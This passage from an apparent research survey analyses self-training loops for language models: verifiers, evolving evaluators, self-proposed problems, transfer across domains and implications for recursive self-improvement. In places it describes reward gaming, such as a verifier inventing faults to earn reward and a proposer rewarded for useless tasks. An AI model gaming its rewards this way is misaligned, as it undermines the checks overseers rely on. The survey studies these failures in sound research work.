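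The trained verifier also helped when it was smaller than the generator. A 4-billion-parameter verifier raised the 8-billion-parameter generator to 26.4% on the easier group of problems, nearly the 27.4% it reached with a verifier of its own size. Without training, the small verifier was no better than the generator's self-checks. Training might therefore have made the weak verifiers in the studies by Song and by Jain more useful.

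Wu and Raghunathan tested the plateau more directly. They took a generator that had stopped improving under standard reinforcement learning and continued training it with access to the verifier's critiques. They kept the verifier frozen and rewarded the generator only when its final revision matched the known answer. On problems the original model occasionally solved, the generator's first-attempt accuracy, without critiques, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems the original model had never solved in 32 attempts, it rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. Spending the same computation on additional standard training gave no further gain.

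A further comparison shows that the better verifier explains only part of the result. The figures here cover both groups of problems.

| Training of the generator | First attempt (%) | After 20 rounds of critique (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning until it levelled off | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Further training with its own, untrained critiques | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Further training with the trained verifier's critiques | 31.2 | 43.3 |

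The generator's own critiques produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, so most of the improvement apparently came from practice at revising rather than from better verification. The trained verifier helped more over many rounds of critique, where it added about four points beyond self-critique.

This is good evidence that a model can move past a plateau that looked final, but none of the three versions was a closed loop, because the answer key supplied every reward, even where the model wrote its own critiques. The trained verifier also depended on reference solutions, which exist only for problems somebody has already solved. It might be able to criticise attempts at unsolved problems, but the experiments did not test that. Wu and Raghunathan also suggest alternating between training the generator and training the verifier, since better generators would supply harder errors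 for the verifier to learn from. They completed only one cycle, and standard generator training alone had improved the model's self-verification only marginally.

### Training a prover and its marker in turn

Before Wu and Raghunathan proposed this alternation, DeepSeek had tried it on proofs. Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language have no answer key. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2*, models started with no generation–verification gap, often declaring their proofs valid despite obvious flaws.

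The developers collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts marked a sample of them, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The developers then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict the experts' mark. But a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while inventing the faults it listed. So the experts also graded the verifier's reports, and the developers used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults are real. Adding the meta-verifier to the verifier's training raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the meta-verifier itself, without reducing the accuracy of the marks.

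The developers then used the verifier's scores as rewards for the proof generator. When the generator assessed its own proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The developers therefore based 24% of the generator's reward on the accuracy of its self-assessment and 76% on the proof itself.

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. The developers replaced the experts with a procedure that used many verdicts per proof:

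1. The verifier writes many independent reports on the proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each report that alleges a fault, several times, and the majority decides whether the report is valid.
3. If enough valid reports agree on the lowest mark, the proof receives that mark.
4. If no valid report finds a fault, the proof receives full marks. Otherwise the developers discard it or send it to an expert.

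This procedure can correctly label proofs that a single verdict gets wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one report has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw. At least one of 64 independent reports will then find it with probability 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. But if each report also has a 5% chance of alleging a fault in a sound proof, about 96% of sound proofs will receive at least one false allegation. The procedure works only because the meta-verifier can dismiss most of these, and checking one alleged fault is easier than searching a whole proof for faults.

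Training on the resulting labels teaches the verifier to find flaws in one attempt that previously took many. This could let a verifier keep pace with its generator using only more computation. But the training cannot correct systematic errors, which are flaws the verifier misses in every attempt.

The automatic procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training. The developers report that its labels agreed well with expert opinion. The final model, using a lot of computation per problem, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own verifier.

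Of the published systems, this one gives the most support to the idea that a verifier can keep up with its generator. The outside contribution fell from expert marks to occasional quality checks, but it never disappeared, because the verifier and meta-verifier that made the automatic labels had both learned from experts. The system also ran two automated rounds, about as many as the closed loops of Song and colleagues took to level off. The published scores compare the finished system with other companies' models, not with a version whose verifier stayed frozen, so they do not isolate the updated verifier's contribution.

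### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator can change many times while outside labels keep the evaluator from drifting. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial, and the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

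The system searches for better code to run around a language model, without retraining the model itself. An archive holds many workspaces, each with code for agents that do a task, evaluators that judge their work, and a meta-agent that edits the code. Each edit adds a workspace to the archive, and the search favours workspaces whose descendants have done well.

The search runs in periods called epochs:

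1. Throughout an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the task agents, so their scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators.
3. At the end of the epoch, the current evaluator and its rivals all judge a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of examples with known labels.
4. A rival takes over only if it does better on the anchor.
5. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

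Step 4 compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy rather than by raw accuracy. If an evaluator has *S* successes and *F* failures on the anchor, the estimate is a low percentile of the probability distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), which describes the plausible values of the evaluator's true accuracy. At the fifth percentile, a rival that was right on 8 of 10 examples scores about 53%, while a current evaluator that was right on 70 of 100 scores about 62%. The current evaluator keeps its place because ten examples are weak evidence of the rival's accuracy.

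Erasing the old scores when the evaluator changes prevents the system from ranking agents by a mixture of two standards. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking. Erasing scores requires marking some work again, so the system changes evaluators less and less often. If each change comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, the re-marking never exceeds twice the total number of evaluations. If the system changed evaluators after every evaluation, the re-marking would grow with the square of that number.

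The largest gains were in writing scientific papers. Iacob and colleagues compared their system with one that ran the same kind of search under a fixed evaluator. Both searches used about the same amount of computation, and four AI reviewers judged papers from the best writer each search found.

| AI reviewer | Accepts from fixed-evaluator writer (%) | Accepts from Red Queen writer (%) |
|---|---|---|
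| Sakana, a prompted model | 1 | 2 |
| DGM-H, from an earlier system | 12 | 43 |
| HGM-H, from the fixed-evaluator search | 64 | 81 |
| The Red Queen system's own reviewer | 10 | 29 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 |

The average acceptance rate was 1.78 times as high. One of the four reviewers came from the same system as the writer, but this accounts for little of the difference, since the ratio is still 1.64 without that reviewer (25.7% and 42.0%). The disagreement among reviewers is a greater concern. One accepted 2% of the papers and another accepted 81% of the same papers, so it is unclear how far any of them measured scientific quality. No human reviewer read the papers.

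The evaluator also learned something that was not in its anchor. The fixed-evaluator search had produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The Red Queen system used the AI-written papers that one reviewer had accepted as test cases, and gave the next reviewer credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions in the anchor. But the researchers chose this extra test, which assumes that the earlier acceptances were mistakes.

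The gains on Olympiad proofs were small. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed pipeline and 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search, and each average has a standard error of about 0.4. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the evolved prover scored slightly below the hand-designed one (4.03 against 4.08). It also earned full marks on fewer attempts (48.3% against 55.0%). At equal computation, the Red Queen prover did no better than the one from the fixed-evaluator search.

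Programming provides the best evidence that generation and verification can improve together. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, a coder evolved alongside an evolving code reviewer passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, while one evolved with a fixed evaluator passed 75.0%. The search with the fixed evaluator stopped finding better coders partway through, while the other search kept improving. Of the accepted edits, 83% on DeepSWE and 90% on Polyglot, another programming test, changed code that the coder and reviewer shared. If a typical edit helps both roles, verification need not lag behind generation. But an edit to shared code could help only one role, and these percentages don't measure the edits' effects.

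In most of these cases, the anchors came from people: accept-or-reject decisions on papers, human marks on Olympiad proofs, and past decisions to accept or reject code changes. The coding case also used executable tests. The evolving evaluators are only learned judges in the survey's ranking of checks, but each must be tested against something more reliable before it can replace the current one.

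Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge in a July 2026 blog post that this protection is also a limit, because fixed ground truth "pins the evaluation to whatever that ground truth can already measure". Once two evaluators agree with every label in the anchor, comparing them with the anchor can no longer show which is better. The researchers hope to add other objectives and keep the anchor only as a safeguard, as they did with the AI-written papers. At the time of the post, they had not yet tested at scale whether the benefits compound over longer runs.

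### Verifiers written by AI

Many tasks have no verifier until somebody writes one. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate the writing of verifiers for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as fixing software or changing an airline booking. It has a language model write a program that checks whether an agent has completed a task. The model is given the task and the starting state of the environment, but no correct solution and no attempts to test its program on.

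Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent. The first is a list of the evidence that the finished verifier will be able to use, so that the verifier doesn't rely on anything else. If an agent claims to have cancelled a booking, for example, the verifier has to check the database rather than trust the claim. The second is a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, because tasks often leave such requirements unstated. The third is a set of nine principles for writing checks, such as accepting correct work in an unexpected form.

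Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of these programs with those of official verifiers that they had first tested for defects. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and counted missing verdicts as errors. Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, while seven ordinary coding agents scored between 0.16 and 0.73. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Veritas scored 0.47 and the best alternative scored 0.39. All of them used the same language model, so verification improved here without any improvement in the generator.

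Most of the mistakes were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official verifiers tend to make the opposite mistake and accept incorrect work. Excessive strictness is safer for a self-training loop because it reduces the amount of training data more than its quality. It becomes harmful if the verifier always rejects the same kind of correct solution, because training would teach the model to avoid that kind of solution.

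Veritas also improved part of its own design in a loop. In each of 32 rounds, a model or a researcher proposed an edit, and the system kept it only if agreement with the official verdicts rose on a separate set of tasks. Four edits were kept. The official verdicts therefore served the same role as the anchor in the Red Queen system, and people had supplied the rule library. Veritas's advantage did not hold for every model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it did worse than OpenAI's own coding agent on all three of the execution-scored tests that produced enough verifiers to compare. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used the generated verifiers to train or improve an agent, so it is unknown whether closer agreement with the official verdicts would lead to more improvement.

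### An experiment that would settle the point

All of these verifiers improved with help from answer keys, expert marks, human decisions or official tests. The open question is whether a verifier can keep up after that help stops. An experiment could answer it by starting with one capable model and running three versions of the same loop for ten or more rounds:

- The first keeps the original verifier frozen.
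- The second retrains the verifier each round on labels it makes itself, by DeepSeek's method of many reports and checks on those reports.
- The third retrains the verifier on correct labels from outside.

All three loops should use the same amount of computation. In each round, they should draw new problems that the current generator solves about 40% of the time. Otherwise the gap might shrink only because the problems had become too easy. The researchers would know the correct answers, but only the third loop would have access to them.

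Researchers should save the generator and the verifier after each round, then have every saved verifier judge solutions from every saved generator. This would repeat the cross-verification study of Song and colleagues, with successive rounds in place of different model sizes. Comparing how accurately different verifiers judge the same generator's solutions would show whether the verifier had improved. Comparing one verifier's accuracy across generators would show whether the generator's mistakes had become harder to detect. Each verifier's accuracy on solutions from its own round would show which change was larger.

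Detecting a verifier that falls behind by one point per round would require a much larger sample than most existing studies use. With 86 problems, the standard error of a model's score is about 5 points, which is too large. With 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong solutions to different problems, the standard error of a verifier's balanced accuracy would be about 0.4 points.

If the gap in the second loop closed as quickly as in the first while the third kept improving, that would mean outside checks sustain progress. If the second loop kept its gap and went on solving more problems, the plateau argument would lose its most disputed premise, at least in that domain. The second loop might also do well for several rounds and then fail as the errors it never catches accumulate, so two or three rounds would not be enough.

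## Whether gains carry over to other domains and new problems

Even if a verifier falls behind its generator in one domain, training in another might improve its judgement enough to restart the loop. In the many-domain model, this prevents a plateau only if the gaps that training opens in other domains add up to at least the gap it uses up. People who expect compounding point to experiments on transfer, but "transfer" can mean three different things. Training a model on mathematics might make its physics answers more accurate, make it better at judging physics answers, or open a generation–verification gap in physics where there was none.

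Suppose a model gets 40% of physics problems right but can't judge physics answers, so it accepts half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, and its gap is zero. If training on mathematics raises its physics accuracy to 60% but doesn't change its judgement, the gap is still zero and a closed loop in physics cannot start. If training instead leaves accuracy at 40% but teaches the model to accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 64% of the accepted answers are right, which is a gap of 24 points.

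Where a gap already exists, improving only the model's answers tends to close it. For example, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% without changing the verifier can shrink the gap from 24 points to 16. If the verifier also improves, so that it accepts 85% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, the gap is 19 points, which is still smaller than the original 24. A model can therefore get better at both answering and judging physics questions and still have less to gain from filtering its own answers. A loop needs gains to transfer to judgement, but most experiments measure only whether they transfer to accuracy.

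### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains. The training method was the best predictor of transfer. Gains from reinforcement learning transferred much better than gains from imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions.

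They checked this by training three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. Two copies imitated correct solutions from a larger model, which wrote one set with its long "thinking" switched on and the other with it off. The third copy wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when its final answer matched the answer key. The table gives average accuracy, calculated from the scores on individual tests.

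| Tests | Before (%) | Imitation, long thinking (%) | Imitation, no thinking (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming and medicine (3) | 36.6 | 37.5 | 35.7 | 46.2 |
| Planning (1) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Conversation, instructions and other language tasks (4) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The planning test has its own row because its results differ so much from the rest. All three copies rose from about 11% to between 65% and 69%, including the one that had learned little mathematics. The untrained model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form, and each of the three kinds of training fixed that. Song and colleagues saw a similar effect in their first round of self-training.

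Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. The planning test badly distorts this index. The copy that imitated solutions without thinking scores 742% on the index for other reasoning tasks, although it got worse at both programming and medicine. Its only large gain was on the planning test, and dividing by its small gain in mathematics inflated the score.

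With the planning test excluded, imitation produced almost no gain on other reasoning tasks, while reinforcement learning produced a gain of about 9.5 points. This is good evidence that training on mathematics can make a model more accurate in other domains. The difference between the methods is also encouraging for self-training. A model in a self-training loop learns from its own answers, as the reinforcement-learning copy did, so it might avoid the losses that imitation caused on language tasks.

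The reason the methods differ is less clear. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal states less than imitation did, and suggest that it therefore preserves more of the model's general ability. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 units for reinforcement learning and 19 to 21 for imitation. But the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation, because on the language tasks reinforcement learning and imitation with long thinking produced nearly the same shift (36.9 and 38.2), while accuracy was 53% with reinforcement learning and 21% with imitation.

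The experiment has two larger limits as evidence for compounding. First, an answer key supplied the rewards, so the training did not depend on the model's judgement, and Huan and colleagues did not test whether that judgement improved. Second, all twelve tests have answers that a researcher can mark. Even the conversational ones consist of questions about a passage or checks on whether a response follows instructions. A model that does better on them has not necessarily become better at legal advice or essays, where checks are scarcest.

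### Training on games

Games are further from school mathematics, and their rules give a score for every match, however many are played. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, with the same model playing both sides. After 400 training steps, they tested the model on eight sets of questions that had not appeared in training, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

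| Model | Before (%) | After imitating games (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Surprisingly, training on poker and tic-tac-toe helped the models with contest mathematics. To find out why, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the models' written reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through problems case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values, as poker players do, in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, as one would expect if they used the method only where it fitted.

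The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the instruction-trained Llama gained 2.0 and the DeepSeek model, whose developers had already trained it to reason, gained 1.4. In a loop that runs for many rounds, most rounds will start from a model that, like the DeepSeek one, has already been trained to reason.

The base models' gains may have come partly from learning how to respond properly. On Pig Dice, a dice game outside the training set, the untrained base model won 0.2% of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. An instruction-trained model won 97.6% without any self-play, and so did a copy that had practised only tic-tac-toe. Averaged over six games, the instruction-trained model won 57.6% and the self-play model 59.5%. Self-play taught the base model many things that ordinary instruction training also teaches.

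Adding more games did not help much either. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4% on the eight question sets after practising poker alone, and adding two more games raised its score by 1.1 points. In the many-domain model, new domains help only if they add transfer of their own, and these games seem to have taught largely overlapping skills.

The choice of opponent mattered more. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found strategies that exploited that opponent. In self-play, it won between 51% and 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. The outcomes stayed hard to predict, as they did in AlphaZero's self-play, so they remained informative.

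Even with exact scoring, training could make the model worse. In tic-tac-toe, the player who moves first has an advantage, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of results for each game and each role, and trained on each result minus that average. If the first player averages 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

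SPIRAL therefore shows transfer to accuracy, mostly in models that still had basic habits to learn. Checking each case of a poker hand might well teach a model to check each case of a proof, but the experiment scored only final answers, so it does not show whether the models became better at judging mathematics.

### Problems the model writes for itself

Transfer between domains is one way to keep a loop going, and a supply of new problems is another. The textbook argument assumes that a model could write these problems itself. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt at this, had a single model both propose and solve programming tasks, with no tasks or answers from people.

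Each task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model proposes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The solver then has to supply whichever part is missing:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it.
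- In induction, the solver sees inputs and outputs and writes the program.

Abduction works like the factoring puzzles described earlier, because the model can pose a task by running a program forwards even if it can't work backwards from the result.

The model also learns which tasks to propose. It attempts each new task several times, and if *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

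0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

A task gets no reward if the solver always solves it or never does. Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver gets right at least once. A task solved once in ten attempts gets 0.9, while one solved half the time gets 0.5.

That lets the proposer earn rewards for useless tasks. A program could scramble its input and print a single digit, which the solver would guess correctly about one time in ten. The proposer would earn 0.9, though the solver would learn nothing from the task. The reward is meant to estimate how much the solver will learn, but it measures only how often the solver succeeds.

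Absolute Zero's gains nevertheless carried over from programming to mathematics. After training only on tasks about code, one 7-billion-parameter model gained 10.9 points on average in mathematics, and a version specialised in code gained 15.2. The code version started 3.6 points behind the other in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead. Zhao and colleagues report that models trained on programming problems from experts gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. Training on self-written problems might transfer better because they cover more kinds of reasoning, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since Absolute Zero also used a new training algorithm.

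Larger code models gained more, improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. This fits the idea that more capable models improve more through self-training, though the larger models' extra capability came from pre-training, not from the loop.

Python scores every answer in Absolute Zero's loop, so the loop is not closed. Relying on Python also limits how the gains could compound. The model became much better at mathematics, but Python cannot mark a proof written in English, so the loop could not start learning from the model's own proofs and could only go back to writing programs. For gains to compound across domains, the model would have to become better at judging its own mathematics, but Zhao and colleagues measured only how well it answered.

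### Problems without an outside check

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the interpreter. Its system starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. Training rewards the challenger for questions at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver's majority answer to each question becomes the training label. This is a closed loop, because the system gets no outside information after pre-training.

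The project page for *R-Zero* gives scores after each round. The table separates mathematics from the average of three general reasoning tests.

| Stage | 4B, mathematics (%) | 4B, general (%) | 8B, mathematics (%) | 8B, general (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 21.9 | 49.2 | 29.6 |
| Questions from an untrained challenger | 44.4 | 26.3 | 51.9 | 31.3 |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 29.7 | 53.4 | 32.8 |
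| Round 2 | 48.4 | 30.4 | 53.8 | 33.3 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 29.8 | 54.7 | 33.4 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The two later rounds together added about one point to the mathematics scores of both models. On the general tests, they added 0.1 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger. New questions did not prevent the slowdown that Song and colleagues saw with a fixed set, although mathematics scores were still rising slowly when training ended.

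Much of the first-round gain on general tests may not be transfer from mathematics, the system's main focus. The largest rise was on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 37.4% to 51.5% on it over three rounds. But Liu and colleagues report 47.2% for the same model before training, using its developers' prompting procedure with worked examples. The two teams may have marked answers differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a better prompt seems to recover about 10 of the 14 points without any training. Training on questions from an untrained challenger also raised the score by about 10 points.

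Majority voting produces less reliable labels as questions get harder. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the solver votes nine times. If each attempt is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. At 55%, the majority is right only 62% of the time, and at 40%, 27% of the time. The challenger earns its reward for finding questions near the edge of the solver's ability, where labels are unreliable.

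Nothing inside the loop can identify the wrong labels, because 60% agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as 60% agreement on the right one. Checking the answer with Python would immediately show whether it is right. R-Zero can still improve for a while if the wrong labels are scattered enough to cancel out, as in the experiments of Wilson and colleagues.

### Later loops and larger supplies of problems

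Several later systems ground the loop in sources outside the model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's challenger and solver but gives the challenger a few human-written examples. A filter then picks moderately difficult questions from both the challenger's questions and a human-written pool. The paper contrasts R-Zero, which it calls ungrounded, with Absolute Zero, which relies on Python, and with SPICE, which draws questions and answers from a large collection of documents.

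*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with known answers to some easy mathematics problems and has the model label harder ones. Over three rounds, the selected problems became harder and the labels became more accurate. One would expect the opposite from majority voting alone, and the result suggests that a small amount of outside information can keep labels reliable on problems somewhat harder than those it covers. With answers to only 10% of the problems, all easy, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning that had answers to every problem. However, the model trained only on a selection of its own labels, so part of their improvement may reflect better selection. Qi and colleagues saw a related effect when practice on their small puzzles raised scores on larger ones.

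The longest of these runs was in a single domain. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model without labelled answers to reason about images of the Earth's surface. Its accuracy on a test set rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds, but the gains had nearly stopped by the sixth.

The developers then tested whether the loop had stalled because of the limits of its verifier or a shortage of problems. They started again with a pool of questions that doubled at each step. The model's accuracy and its verifier's score both kept rising, and they concluded that the earlier plateau came mainly from a lack of varied data. This is some of the best evidence that a stalled loop can still improve. Song and colleagues trained repeatedly on one set of problems, so part of the plateau they observed may have had the same cause.

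But the larger pool came from an existing dataset rather than from the model, and doubling it also increased training. If each further step requires twice as many questions, ten steps require about a thousand times the original supply. The loop would keep improving, but more and more slowly if new questions arrived at a constant rate.

Researchers have also applied self-training loops to questions with less definite answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) notes that earlier systems that write their own questions often do badly on open-domain questions, which can be on any topic, because they lack varied data and tools. It gives the model a search engine and reports that the resulting agents match or exceed strong agents trained on human-written questions. The search engine supplies outside information, so this result favours the view that external checks set the limit. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play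 to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. A judge makes more kinds of task possible, but one that learns only from the loop's own output will miss the same errors as the solver.

### Facts, where reasoning helps little

The trivia results of Song and colleagues cast doubt on whether models that get better at reasoning also get better at filtering their answers to factual questions, as they should if gaps open readily across domains. The study used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, and scored each answer by the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct". The table shows results for the better of two ways of setting the filtering threshold.

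| Qwen-2 model, parameters (billions) | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.9 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 29.1 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 41.5 | 0.28 |

On trivia, the gap was also below one point for the smallest model in the family, which has 0.5 billion parameters. The largest model had a 17-point gap on sudoku but was no better than the others at picking out its correct trivia answers.

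Davidson and colleagues revise this conclusion because the models in their own experiments recognised facts before they could recall them. They suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the Qwen-2 models had seen the facts in Natural Questions so often that recall had caught up with recognition.

This can only be part of the explanation. The largest Qwen-2 model got nearly 60% of the questions wrong, so recall had not caught up on all of them. The test more likely mixed facts the model had learned well with facts it had barely learned, leaving few in between.

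Newer models do show a generation–verification gap on some factual questions. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the correct score half the time, but when judging scores it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it judged its own wrong answers equally well, filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to 87% among the answers it kept. That estimate is probably too high, because models tend to be worse at rejecting their own mistakes, but the result shows that facts are not always beyond the reach of self-training.

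The facts a model can recognise but not recall depend on what people have written. The models' recall had largely caught up with recognition for stock prices, which many sources repeat, but it never did for lottery numbers. Asking the models to reason for longer made no meaningful difference to recall or overall recognition. More practice at reasoning during training might have a different effect, but a self-training loop can at most bring out facts that the model has partly learned, because no amount of reasoning will produce a lottery number it has never seen.

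The same study comes close to measuring a gap in one domain before and after training in another. Davidson and colleagues taught models a set of invented facts, then trained them on about a thousand sentences of unrelated ones. The models soon could no longer recall the first set but could still recognise it fairly well. The difference between recognition and recall therefore widened, but only because recall got worse.

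A wider difference between recognition and recall may not help a loop. Suppose that a model recalls 60% of a set of facts and, when it checks its own answers, accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a gap of 20 points. After unrelated training, the model's recall falls to 5% but its judgement stays the same. Filtering now raises accuracy from 5% to about 12%, a gap of 7 points. Recognition is further ahead of recall than before, but the model writes so few right answers that most of the ones it accepts are wrong. The loop might slowly recover some of the forgotten facts, but this would not add to what the model originally knew.

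A model's judgement can also lag behind its answers when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on new answers to old questions, the models gave the new answers but accepted both the new and the old ones as correct. The training text had never stated that the old answers were now wrong. A closed loop would therefore accept an outdated answer whenever the model produced one.

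### Measuring transfer against the threshold

Huan et al., Liu et al., Zhao et al. and Huang et al. all reported transfer as accuracy. None of them measured the generation–verification gap in one domain before and after training in another, so their results are compatible with both strong compounding and no compounding.

Researchers would need to measure how many points of gap open in one domain for each point of accuracy gained in another. If this ratio, *r*, is the same for every pair of *n* domains, the threshold is (n − 1)r = 1. Real ratios will be unequal, so researchers would need to measure both directions for each pair.

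| Each point gained in | Opens in mathematics | Opens in programming | Opens in physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Programming | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Physics | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

A point gained in mathematics opens 1.5 points of gap in the other two domains. If training turns those 1.5 points into accuracy, they open only 0.42 points more, and the next two steps add 0.38 and 0.14. The gains total about 3.6 points, including the first, and then the process stops. To reach the threshold for runaway improvement, all the ratios would have to be nearly twice as large. (In linear algebra terms, the table's largest eigenvalue is 0.53 and would have to exceed one.) Researchers who measured only how mathematics affects other domains would therefore badly overestimate the chance of runaway improvement.

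To find one of these ratios, researchers could run a closed loop in physics until it stalls, then train the model on mathematics and return to physics:

1. Before and after the mathematics training, measure the physics gap on problems with known answers that the loop never sees.
2. Have the old and new versions of the model judge the same saved physics answers, to separate better judgement from a change in the answers.
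3. Restart the physics loop and see whether accuracy rises beyond its earlier plateau.

The experiment should start with a model that already follows instructions, since base models can gain a lot just by learning to answer in the right form. A control copy should skip the mathematics and spend the same computation on more physics problems, because the RemoteZero result suggests that fresh problems alone can restart a loop. If both copies improve equally after the restart, the mathematics has added nothing.

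The effect could easily be too small to notice. At a ratio of 0.2, a gain of ten points in mathematics would add two points to the physics gap. A usable test would need thousands of problems in each domain. That is feasible for mathematics and programming but expensive in fields where experts have to mark the answers.

The measurement would also have to continue after the first restart. Suppose the physics loop gains five points after the first round of mathematics training, two after the second and none after the third. The ratios would shrink as the model improved, and a table that started above the threshold could fall below it within a few rounds.

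## What each view implies for models of recursive self-improvement

Self-training is only one way AI systems can help build better AI systems. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists six feedback loops. AI could find new ways to manufacture chips, design better chips for existing factories, make pre-training cheaper, make pre-training more effective, or rewrite the software that surrounds a model. It could also find ways to fine-tune its own parameters, which is the only loop of the six that resembles self-training.

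The other loops are forms of AI research automation, in which AI systems design and test improvements to AI. They also have a generator and a verifier, but the verifier is usually an experiment. Suppose an AI system proposes a new training method. To check it, the system can train two small models, one with each method, and compare them. It doesn't need to know in advance which will do better, so its own judgement does not limit it in the way that judgement limits a closed loop. What it needs is computing power for the experiment and time to wait for the result. AlphaEvolve has already worked in this way on a small scale. It found algorithms that cut the training time of a language model by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

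AI progress could therefore continue even if self-training plateaus. A model could stop learning from its own answers while better training methods, found by AI, continued to improve its successors. A self-training loop could also work without leading to runaway improvement. It might take a model to perfect scores in contest mathematics without making it any better at AI research. Even if the model did become a better researcher, the difficulty of finding further improvements might grow faster than its skill.

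### A growth model for automated research

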